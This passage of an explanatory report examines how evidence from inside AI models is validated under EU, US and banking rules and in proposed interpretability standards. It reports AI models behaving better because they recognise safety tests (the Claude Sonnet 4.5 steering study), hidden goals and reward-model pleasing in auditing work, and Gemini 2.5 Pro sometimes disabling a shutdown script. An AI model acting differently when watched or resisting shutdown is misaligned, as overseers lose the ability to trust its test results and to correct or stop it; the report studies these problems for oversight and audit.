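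Even where the duty applies, the first person to check the file may work for the provider. A company that makes hiring software, for example, normally assesses its own compliance. EU countries designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess compliance, but according to the July regulation, designation currently concerns only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, among those listed in Annex III. Verma and colleagues describe a broader role for notified bodies that includes evaluating systems for hiring, grading and welfare.

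Verma and colleagues also note that the Act specifies no techniques or enforcement mechanisms for achieving explainability in audits. They see this partly as an opportunity for researchers to try different approaches. That view is fair while methods are changing quickly, but the lack of detail gives companies little guidance on how much checking is enough.

A provider may not have access to the model's internals, because many companies build products on another company's language model and see only its text outputs. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If that agreement doesn't cover activations, the provider can't run a probe or a circuit search.

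The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. For the AI systems it supervises, it can order companies to provide access and explanations and to keep relevant data, and it can appoint outside experts and auditors. A company that supplies misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine. These powers could let an outside expert rerun a company's analysis, although the provision doesn't specify whether "access" includes weights or activations.

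### What the most capable models must pass

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced ones have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave.

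Interpretability fits this wording badly. Some methods are at the forefront of research, but the field has no agreed benchmark and hardly any standardised protocols. A developer could therefore meet the duty with behavioural tests alone, and one that added internal evidence would have no recognised procedure to follow.

Until a European standard exists, providers can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Following a European standard would create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the duties the standard covers, but following the code doesn't. A provider that follows neither has to show that it complies in some other adequate way.

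*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats a lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk, but leaves interpretability out of its examples of evaluation methods. Those examples include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations, model organisms and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Developers may also use other methods. The chapter also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, where a tool that suggests new hypotheses could be useful.

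Any evaluation must meet three conditions. They would apply, for example, if a developer reported that a probe had found no sign that its model recognised safety tests.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of flaws in the method. The chapter suggests ways to show this, including large samples, measures of statistical power, controls for confounding variables, and repeated runs under different conditions. For the probe, the developer could run the usual control with scrambled labels and check that the probe responds to signs of a test and not just to formal language. The chapter offers its list as examples, so a developer can choose among them.

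External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The developer could document how the test setting differs from real use and how varied its tests were. For a probe trained on obvious test prompts, this would mean showing that it also works on subtle ones. If the developer had validated the probe only on model organisms, the evidence would be limited because it is not yet known whether results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

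Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Circuit discovery could pass this test even though Mahale found that its results often change when an analyst picks other defensible settings. The developer would have to vary the settings to expose this problem, and the chapter mentions doing so only as one way to show internal validity.

The chapter sets no maximum error rate. Its closest requirement is that a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessments. The chapter gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of a source of uncertainty. A company that relied on a probe would therefore have good reason to check how often similar probes had missed what they were meant to detect, but it wouldn't have to publish the answer or reach a particular figure.

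Companies report their results to the AI Office before releasing a model. The report must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs. A reader can use five conversations to check whether the scoring of a behavioural test makes sense, but to check a probe's results they would also need the activations, the probe itself and its training examples. The AI Office can request more samples, but the public gets only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

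| EU rule | Closest it comes to naming a method | Closest it comes to a validation test or error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, technical documentation | Technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Signed test reports and metrics for compliance |
| Article 13, information for deployers | Technical abilities that help explain an output | Instructions must be correct |
| Article 14, human oversight | "Interpretation tools and methods available", as an example | Overseers must be able to interpret outputs correctly |
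| Article 86, explanations for individuals | None | Explanations must be clear and meaningful |
| Article 55, the most advanced models | Standardised protocols and tools | Adversarial testing of the model |
| Code of practice, safety chapter | Model organisms, among other examples | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, plus a margin for past accuracy |

Standards could fill some of these gaps, but the European ones are late. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes approaches to making machine-learning systems explainable. It can help an organisation decide what kind of explanation its users need, but it doesn't set a threshold for accepting a circuit or a feature label as correct.

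### American states and bank supervisors

US state laws on frontier AI focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Neither law specifies an interpretability method, a test for validating one or an acceptable error rate.

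SB 53 could still affect how developers write about internal evidence, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer announces that its model has no hidden goals after only running a tool that often misses them. The statement could mislead people even if the developer reported the tool's output accurately. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer could point out that nobody had agreed on what validation such a tool needs.

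Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires audits from 2028. The questions about validation will matter there too, because an audit requirement doesn't by itself determine what evidence should satisfy the auditor.

Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for longer. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, US supervisors divided the validation of a bank's models into three parts: examining whether the model's design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and influence to get problems fixed. US supervisors issued new model-risk guidance in April 2026, but the three parts of validation remain useful for thinking about what an explanation lacks.

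A bank can check its default predictions by counting the borrowers who eventually default. It can't check a circuit this way, because nobody observes the "true circuit" behind a prediction, but it can test predictions that follow from the circuit. If the circuit implies that the model ignores postcode for borrowers with long credit histories, the bank can change those borrowers' postcodes in the model's input and see whether their scores change. Such tests would bring explanations closer to the standard that banks already apply to forecasts.

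Canada's banking supervisor takes a principles-based approach to model risk in Guideline E-23, which includes AI and applies from May 2027. The supervisor expects institutions to manage models in proportion to their risk, and doesn't prescribe an interpretability method or an error rate. This flexibility makes sense because the guideline covers everything from simple formulas to language models, but it leaves each institution to decide when to trust an explanation.

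### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

International auditing standards, such as ISA 500 for financial audits and ISAE 3000 for other assurance work, require auditors to obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the amount of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on its relevance to the claim and its reliability.

An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious mistake is higher, and may need less when the evidence is very good. But collecting more evidence doesn't necessarily help if the evidence is poor. Auditors generally trust evidence they obtain themselves or get from an independent source more than evidence the company prepared.

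Suppose the provider of the hiring software claims that its rankings don't depend on applicants' gender, and supports this with a circuit diagram. The diagram shows attention heads that carry information about qualifications and experience, and none that carry information about gender.

The diagram may show that the model uses qualifications, but this is only partly relevant to a claim about something the model doesn't use. To support that claim, the diagram would have to include every pathway that matters. Even the Mary circuit doesn't do that, and a bias could easily exist in the parts a diagram omits, such as backup components that become active only in unusual applications.

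A circuit diagram's reliability depends on settings that the provider chose, so more diagrams made with those settings would add very little evidence. The auditor should choose some of the settings, rerun the search, and compare the resulting circuit with random circuits of the same size.

A list of sparse autoencoder features would be even weaker evidence. The provider might show that the features most active during ranking have labels such as "technical skills" and "years of experience", but this doesn't show how they affect the ranking. The autoencoder might have no separate feature for gender, or might spread information about gender over many features whose labels don't mention it. An auditor also shouldn't assume that a label supports a conclusion because it sounds related, as the AI auditor in Yoo's experiment often did.

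An ordinary experiment would be better evidence for this claim. The auditor could take a few thousand applications, change only the details that indicate gender, and measure how much each ranking changes. This tests the claim directly, and the auditor controls it. Internal evidence would then have a narrower use. If the rankings didn't change, patching could help check whether the model contains a pathway that these applications failed to trigger.

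Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has done enough work to state a positive conclusion, such as that the company's report is fair in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise, but must still do enough work to give the reader a meaningful level of confidence. A developer's statement that its tools "found no sign of deception" resembles limited assurance, but the developer can't show that it meets this requirement if nobody knows how often the tools miss deception.

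### Did the model behave well because it recognised the test?

Developers do publish some evidence from inside their models, and its best-known use is to check whether a model detects that it is being tested. Testers can't settle this from the model's answers, since the model may detect the test without its answers showing it.

Anthropic tried to address this in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. The model had behaved well in misalignment tests, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic wanted evidence that the model's good behaviour did not come only from recognising tests.

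The researchers looked for representations inside the model linked to recognising artificial or suspicious situations, then suppressed them by steering and repeated some of the tests. As a control, they steered the model in random ways to check whether any disturbance of similar strength would have the same effect. In some cases, suppressing the representations made bad behaviour more common. This suggests that recognising the test accounted for part of the model's good behaviour, though Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors.

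This experiment gives stronger evidence than reading feature labels because it includes an intervention and a control. Its result was also partly unfavourable to the developer's own model, which is a reason to take it seriously. It still leaves three things unvalidated.

Nobody knows for certain in which conversations the model recognised a test, so the researchers couldn't measure how completely they had suppressed that recognition. If some of it remained, the repeated tests would make the model look safer than it is. The suppressed representations may also carry other information. For example, a direction that is active in artificial situations might also help the model notice harmful requests, so suppressing it could increase bad behaviour for a reason unrelated to testing. Random steering doesn't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to carry such specific information.

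Finally, the experiment doesn't establish how the unmodified model behaves in ordinary use. The researchers changed the model's internals in an artificial situation, and steering may put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself.

Researchers could address part of this with a model organism that behaves well only when it sees a known sign of a test. They could then measure how often suppressing the representations brings out the hidden behaviour. The method would still need testing on models that learned to recognise tests by themselves.

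### Can an outsider repeat the analysis?

To repeat an experiment like this, an outside assessor needs the same version of the model and a way to read and change its activations, not just chat with it. They also need the prompts the developer used to find the representations, the steering strength, the random controls and the scoring rules. With all of this, they can check whether the developer carried out and reported the experiment correctly.

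However, an exact repetition would only reproduce the developer's choices, so it wouldn't reveal whether the result depends on the particular prompts used. For an independent test, the assessor should write new prompts, find the representations again and see whether suppressing them has the same effect.

The EU's code of practice makes this possible in principle. It requires companies to give evaluation teams adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate", as well as the model version with the fewest safety measures. Teams should also get relevant training data and past results where appropriate, along with enough computing power and time. Under the code, 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators get the same kind of access, subject to security rules.

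But "as appropriate" gives the company a lot of discretion, particularly since it has to weigh access against the risk that someone steals the model. The code also lets a company go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

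Evaluators who study a model after its release can expect less access. The code entitles an adequate number of them to free use of the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with fewer safety measures. The developer may provide this access through an interface, and this part of the code doesn't mention activations. These evaluators could therefore dispute a developer's claims about the model's behaviour, but might have no way to repeat an analysis of the model's internals. They can publish their findings, and the developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

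Some outside organisations now work more closely with frontier developers (METR at Anthropic; Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI). This makes it more realistic to repeat internal analyses. Assessors can find out how an experiment was done by reading internal documents and questioning staff, but to find out whether it works, they also need to run the model with access to its activations.

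"An independent organisation reviewed our interpretability analysis" could mean that the organisation read the report, reran the code or designed a new experiment. These support the developer's result to very different degrees, so it is useful for a regulator to ask which parts of the result the organisation reproduced.

### A lead or a basis for assurance

Evidence from a model's internals can be useful even when it is too weak to support assurance. In Anthropic's auditing game with a model that tried to please reward models, a sparse autoencoder led a researcher to the crucial training documents. The team didn't have to trust the feature's label, because they could read the documents. A false lead would have lost them some time.

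A developer that uses the same tool to argue for releasing a model is in a different position. If the tool finds nothing, there are no documents to read, and the argument depends on how often the tool misses things. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that a model has a hidden goal. Let $s$ be the share of models with hidden goals in which the tool raises an alarm, and $f$ the share of models without them in which it raises a false alarm. Then

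$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f},\qquad P(\text{goal}\mid\text{no alarm})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a tool detects 60% of hidden goals with a false alarm rate of 20%. An alarm raises the probability from 10% to 25%. The model still probably has no hidden goal, but an auditor would have a good reason to investigate. If there is no alarm, the probability falls only to about 5%. That is some reassurance, but a regulator might not accept that much risk in a very capable model.

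The tool is therefore quite useful for deciding where an auditor should look, but a silent result is poor evidence that a regulator can safely stop looking. To bring the probability of a hidden goal after a silent result below 1%, the tool would have to detect about 93% of hidden goals with the same false alarm rate. The best tool in AuditBench fell far short of that success rate. AuditBench also includes no harmless models, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate needed for the calculation.

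## Which standards have been proposed, and would they be enough?

Researchers have proposed standards for stating a causal claim, scoring an explanation, reviewing published work and justifying a decision that relies on that work. None would be enough alone, because each addresses a different failure and all depend on someone carrying out the checks correctly. Most have also not been put into practice.

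### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want to stop researchers from presenting a good score as proof of a causal claim, a practice their surveys suggested is common. They borrow their remedy from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training programme raised wages has to state the assumptions behind the claim, so that economists who disagree can see which assumptions they are disputing. One might be that a person's place on the programme doesn't affect anyone else's wages. Another might be that, after allowing for recorded differences such as age, people who joined the programme would have earned the same without it as people who didn't join.

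Lin and Liu's rule has five parts. In the abstract, researchers say whether their claim is causal and name the identification strategy behind it. In the main text, they list their assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For every core assumption, the detailed version of the rule requires a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would count as contrary evidence.

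Lin and Liu sketch such a disclosure for the Mary circuit. With Wang and colleagues' results filled in, it might look like this:

| Requirement | Disclosure for the Mary circuit |
|---|---|
| Say whether the claim is causal | Yes, these 26 heads cause GPT-2 small to prefer the right name |
| Name the identification strategy | Activation patching and ablation |
| List the assumptions | The circuit contains every pathway that matters, patching doesn't activate an idle pathway, and the logit difference captures the behaviour |
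| Stress the assumptions | Search for heads whose removal makes the circuit and the model differ, and check whether other heads take over when the Name Movers are gone |
| Say what follows if they fail | The heads are enough to produce most of the preference under mean ablation, but they aren't the whole mechanism |

The first assumption is false, because the circuit leaves out the MLP blocks and the search found large differences. The second fails for at least one ablation, because knocking out the Name Movers activates the backup heads. Whether the third holds depends on how the claim is worded. The logit difference measures how the model chooses between the two names, but the model's top prediction may be a third word, so the measure doesn't show how the model completes the sentence.

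Lin and Liu complain that Wang and colleagues never dealt with parallel pathways, which is unfair because Wang and colleagues reported backup heads. The rule would mainly have put such results where a hurried reader, such as a regulator, would see them.

Disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true, and researchers can avoid the disclosure rule by not using causal language. A developer could write that a feature "is associated with" honesty and let readers infer causation. Researchers could also paste in standard disclosures. To counter this, Lin and Liu propose giving reviewers guidance on recognising empty disclosures and giving authors a template for each method, though templates might also make pasting easier.

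### Measuring five things

Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction, circuits by faithfulness and steering by changes in behaviour. This makes the methods hard to compare, even though people use all three to steer models. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every method on the same five dimensions. The examples in the table are invented.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
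|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions | The method estimates that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 1.0, but the real drop is 0.6, so the error is 0.4 |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for | Ablating the components has a meaningful effect on 70 of 100 prompts, so coverage is 0.7 |
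| Stability | Whether findings survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases | Two runs with different seeds find mostly the same features |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Ablating the circuit removes 75% of the logit difference and barely affects other tasks |
| Human interpretability | Whether people understand the model better with the explanation | People predict 75% of the model's answers with it and 60% without it, a gain of 15 points |

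For autoencoders, completeness here includes how much of its performance the model keeps when reconstructed activations replace the originals. If the model's average prediction error is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with the activations set to zero and 3.2 with the reconstruction, then the reconstruction recovers 90% of the performance lost by setting them to zero. This measure differs from Wang and colleagues' completeness test, and attribution faithfulness also differs from a circuit's faithfulness.

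One measure of stability is how much a result $m$ varies across settings:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{highest } m-\text{lowest } m}{\text{average } m}.$$

If three settings give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the sensitivity is $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71, and lower is better. But if $m$ is a performance score, two settings could produce contradictory circuits that both score 0.87, and the sensitivity would be 0. Barez and colleagues also require a study's main claims to hold when the settings change. Mahale's filing rule, which counts how many specifications support the same statement, is one way to check this.

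They recommend a five-step protocol:

1. Define the model, the layers, the behaviour and what counts as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, individual neurons or ordinary probes.
3. Apply the method with different seeds, settings and training details.
4. Evaluate the results on all five dimensions.
5. Report every dimension, including failures and behaviour the method didn't explain.

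The last step is a good defence against selective reporting because a missing score is easy to notice. But Barez and colleagues concede that other metrics may suit some cases better, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that a method can do well on one task and badly on another. A full evaluation might also require too many resources for large studies, and studies with human participants are slow and subjective. An explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher might mean nothing to a doctor. Barez and colleagues therefore call the framework a starting point. A regulator can use it to see what a developer left out, but it doesn't define what counts as a pass.

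### Review that continues after publication

People often point out flaws in published work in forum comments, Twitter threads or private messages, where later readers are unlikely to find them. Lan and colleagues propose collecting this knowledge on a platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, and others could criticise or continue them at any time. The platform would complement peer review.

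The discussions would also produce guidelines. Someone might propose that every circuit paper include a certain test, citing a study in which the test exposed an error. Others might reply that the study was flawed. An auditor could then read the evidence on both sides before deciding whether to require the test.

Lan and colleagues also want to track what each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out false, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. In the dispute over how small networks combine rearrangements, for example, the system would have warned anyone relying on the coset account once Wu, Jaburi and colleagues undermined its causal tests.

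There are too many claims for people to trace by hand, so Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents trace them and run the code behind papers, with humans checking the agents' work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents a related pipeline that evaluates interpretability research by running its code instead of relying on the written account. Its test projects included ten published ones, such as a study of how language models track characters' beliefs.

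Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent, a 2001 standard for what biologists must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. They also cite GRADE, which doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence, and High Integrity C++, a set of rules for writing reliable software for cars and aircraft. These precedents support reporting rules better than grades. Interpretability researchers could list all their settings, as biologists do, without knowing whether the result is right, but grading certainty is harder when nobody knows the right answer.

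The platform would need many volunteers, and researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope that public records of reviews and replications would help people's careers, much as programmers benefit from showing their contributions to shared code. Guidelines that can change at any time could also cause trouble for regulators, since a company needs to know which version applied when it filed its report. Fixed, dated editions would solve that problem but would be slower to correct.

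### Connecting the evidence to a decision

Even a correct explanation of a model may not justify a decision based on the model's output. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each claim they use to justify a consequential decision.

Mukundan and colleagues' main example is an employer that wants to automatically reject job applicants whom a model predicts will leave within a year. The model made good predictions about past employees, and managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is claiming that a rejected applicant would probably leave, that the applicant lacks diligence, and that rejecting such applicants improves recruitment. The test on past employees supports only the first claim, and only for people like its past hires. Mukundan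 and colleagues would require the employer to withdraw the claim about diligence and postpone automatic rejection until it had better evidence.

A perfect circuit might show that a career break lowered the applicant's score, but it wouldn't show whether people who take career breaks lack diligence.

In a Validity Case, the institution must explain what its claim means, whether its data measure that, what else could explain the results, and why the evidence applies to these people in this setting. It must also name who will answer challenges and say what would make it stop relying on the claim. An assessor then reaches one of four findings.

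| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend its use, investigate and reconsider past decisions |

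Mukundan and colleagues discuss claims about people, but an auditor could ask the same questions about a claim that a probe detects deception. For example, the auditor could ask whether the probe responds to deception or to any text about lying.

The proposal also handles rival explanations sensibly. If several remain possible, the assessor asks whether the same action would be justified under each, so the institution can't simply pick the most convenient one.

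There is no universal accuracy threshold, so much depends on the assessor's expertise and independence. Two assessors might disagree, and Mukundan and colleagues say researchers should test whether they do. They also warn that "A completed template alone provides no assurance."

### Useful tools or full understanding?

Researchers could instead judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical problems. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now favours work that researchers can test on today's models, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

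One proposed standard is the proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for a goal for future models. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, a suitable proxy task is suppressing that behaviour in a model that already shows it. The team that proposed this standard cites Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the rate of bad behaviour in tests from 0% to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

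The team's own experience is probably its best argument. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with few features, but couldn't say what a better score meant. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did help people discover things they weren't looking for, such as a hidden goal, but the team decided that this wasn't useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. It probably wouldn't have reached that conclusion from reconstruction scores alone.

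Google DeepMind accepts that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A similar problem arose in the Sonnet experiment, where several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests, but not all of them made it behave worse. Stopping the mentions therefore didn't show which direction was right. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is another case of the identification problem. Success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that are consistent with success on the proxy but failure on the real goal.

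*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the search for full understanding. It compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. The fix may work, but nobody knows when it will stop working. Someone who understands why a safety method works is more likely to know whether it will work on a very different future model, or at least to be warned before it fails.

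The essay also argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. They can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanation, or use causal scrubbing, and check how much performance remains. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, but methods have improved. The Mary circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, while a newer approach explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. It also passes a stricter ablation test, which uses averages over all the pretraining data. But this approach requires training a new, sparser model, so it doesn't yet explain models that companies already use.

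One commenter on the essay considers full understanding unattainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter adds that backup components make even a rough version of this difficult. Another commenter sees a limit to pragmatic methods, because training a model against a warning signal encourages behavior that the signal doesn't detect. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worries that planning for foreseeable benefits steers researchers away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

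The two sides partly agree. Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and it counts correctly predicting the effects of interventions as a proxy task. The essay agrees that research needs measurable feedback. For an auditor today, proxy tasks are the more useful standard, because a test that every method fails can't show which methods are better. But the ambitious side is right about what proxy tasks leave uncertain, and that uncertainty matters most for models unlike those researchers have tested.

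### When the check itself is wrong

A validation procedure can also produce false results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) audited five safety benchmarks using two small language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They edited the questions to see whether scores changed when the meaning changed and stayed the same when only the wording did. These weren't interpretability benchmarks, but similar errors could affect those too.

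On a test of social stereotypes, the scoring program marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer. Mistral's score of 0.99 therefore meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype, though it looked like excellent fairness. Another program couldn't read 56% of Qwen's answers on a different benchmark and counted them all as wrong. On two benchmarks, one kind of edit never reached the model. The check that had put the failure rate below 2% had examined a different part of the code.

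The researchers introduced another error while fixing the first ones. Their new program looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely tokens. Usually neither was there, so the program used a default answer. As a result, changes in wording appeared to have exactly zero effect, which is what a good benchmark should show.

One result was ambiguous even without a bug. On a benchmark about social bias, Qwen's accuracy was close to chance, and its scores didn't change at all when the researchers changed the demographic group. The unchanged scores could mean that the model was perfectly fair or that the benchmark wasn't working.

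Readers couldn't have detected these problems from the final scores. Interpretability has had at least one similar case, the faulty ablation program that Huang found.

Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit must pass before it can report a confirmed result. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass, because two of the checks weren't fully in place. The checks also involve arbitrary choices. For example, one requires a change in wording to move scores by at least 0.02, although the margin of error for a score based on 200 questions can be about 0.07.

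A more useful proposal is for auditors to publish a record of their errors. For each error, the record would state how they found it, what the wrong number looked like, how much the correction changed that number, and whether an earlier repair had caused the error. Keeping this record takes little effort and gives outsiders something specific to check. The proposal comes from only one case study, though, which doesn't show how common such errors are.

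A completed checklist might not reveal these errors and could make people trust the results more. Lan and colleagues warn about this false sense of rigour and want guidelines to be only one consideration in judging a study. Companies could also game a standard. For example, a developer using Barez and colleagues' framework could choose weak baselines or easy prompts and still report all five dimensions. An independent party should therefore choose some of the tests and keep part of the data private, as MIB does for its leaderboards.

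Finally, a standard can lock in a weak method. Lan and colleagues would keep guidelines to a minimum and drop any that proved arbitrary. It would also help if standards specified the question and the controls but left the method open. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A rule that required a circuit analysis would have added a lot of work when a simple change to the prompt was enough to answer the question.

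### Who could adopt these standards?

| Proposal | Who could adopt it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of assumptions | Conferences, journals and regulators | A recommendation to the conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML |
| Five-dimension framework | Researchers, developers and evaluators | Published in November 2026 as a starting point |
| Continuous review | Researchers, with auditors using the guidelines | The platform had no users when Lan and colleagues proposed it |
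| Validity Case | Regulators, public purchasers and institutions that use AI | A proposal whose effectiveness nobody has tested |
| Proxy tasks | Research teams | Google DeepMind's team uses them, and an Anthropic team uses them mainly as a final check |
| Record of errors | Anyone who carries out an audit | Li and colleagues published their own |

Conferences could introduce the disclosure rule most easily because they already give authors checklists. But that would cover only research papers, and developers usually present safety evidence in system cards and reports to regulators. The EU's AI Office could ask for the same list of assumptions and a record of errors when a developer relies on evidence from inside its model. A developer that did the analysis carefully should already have most of this information.
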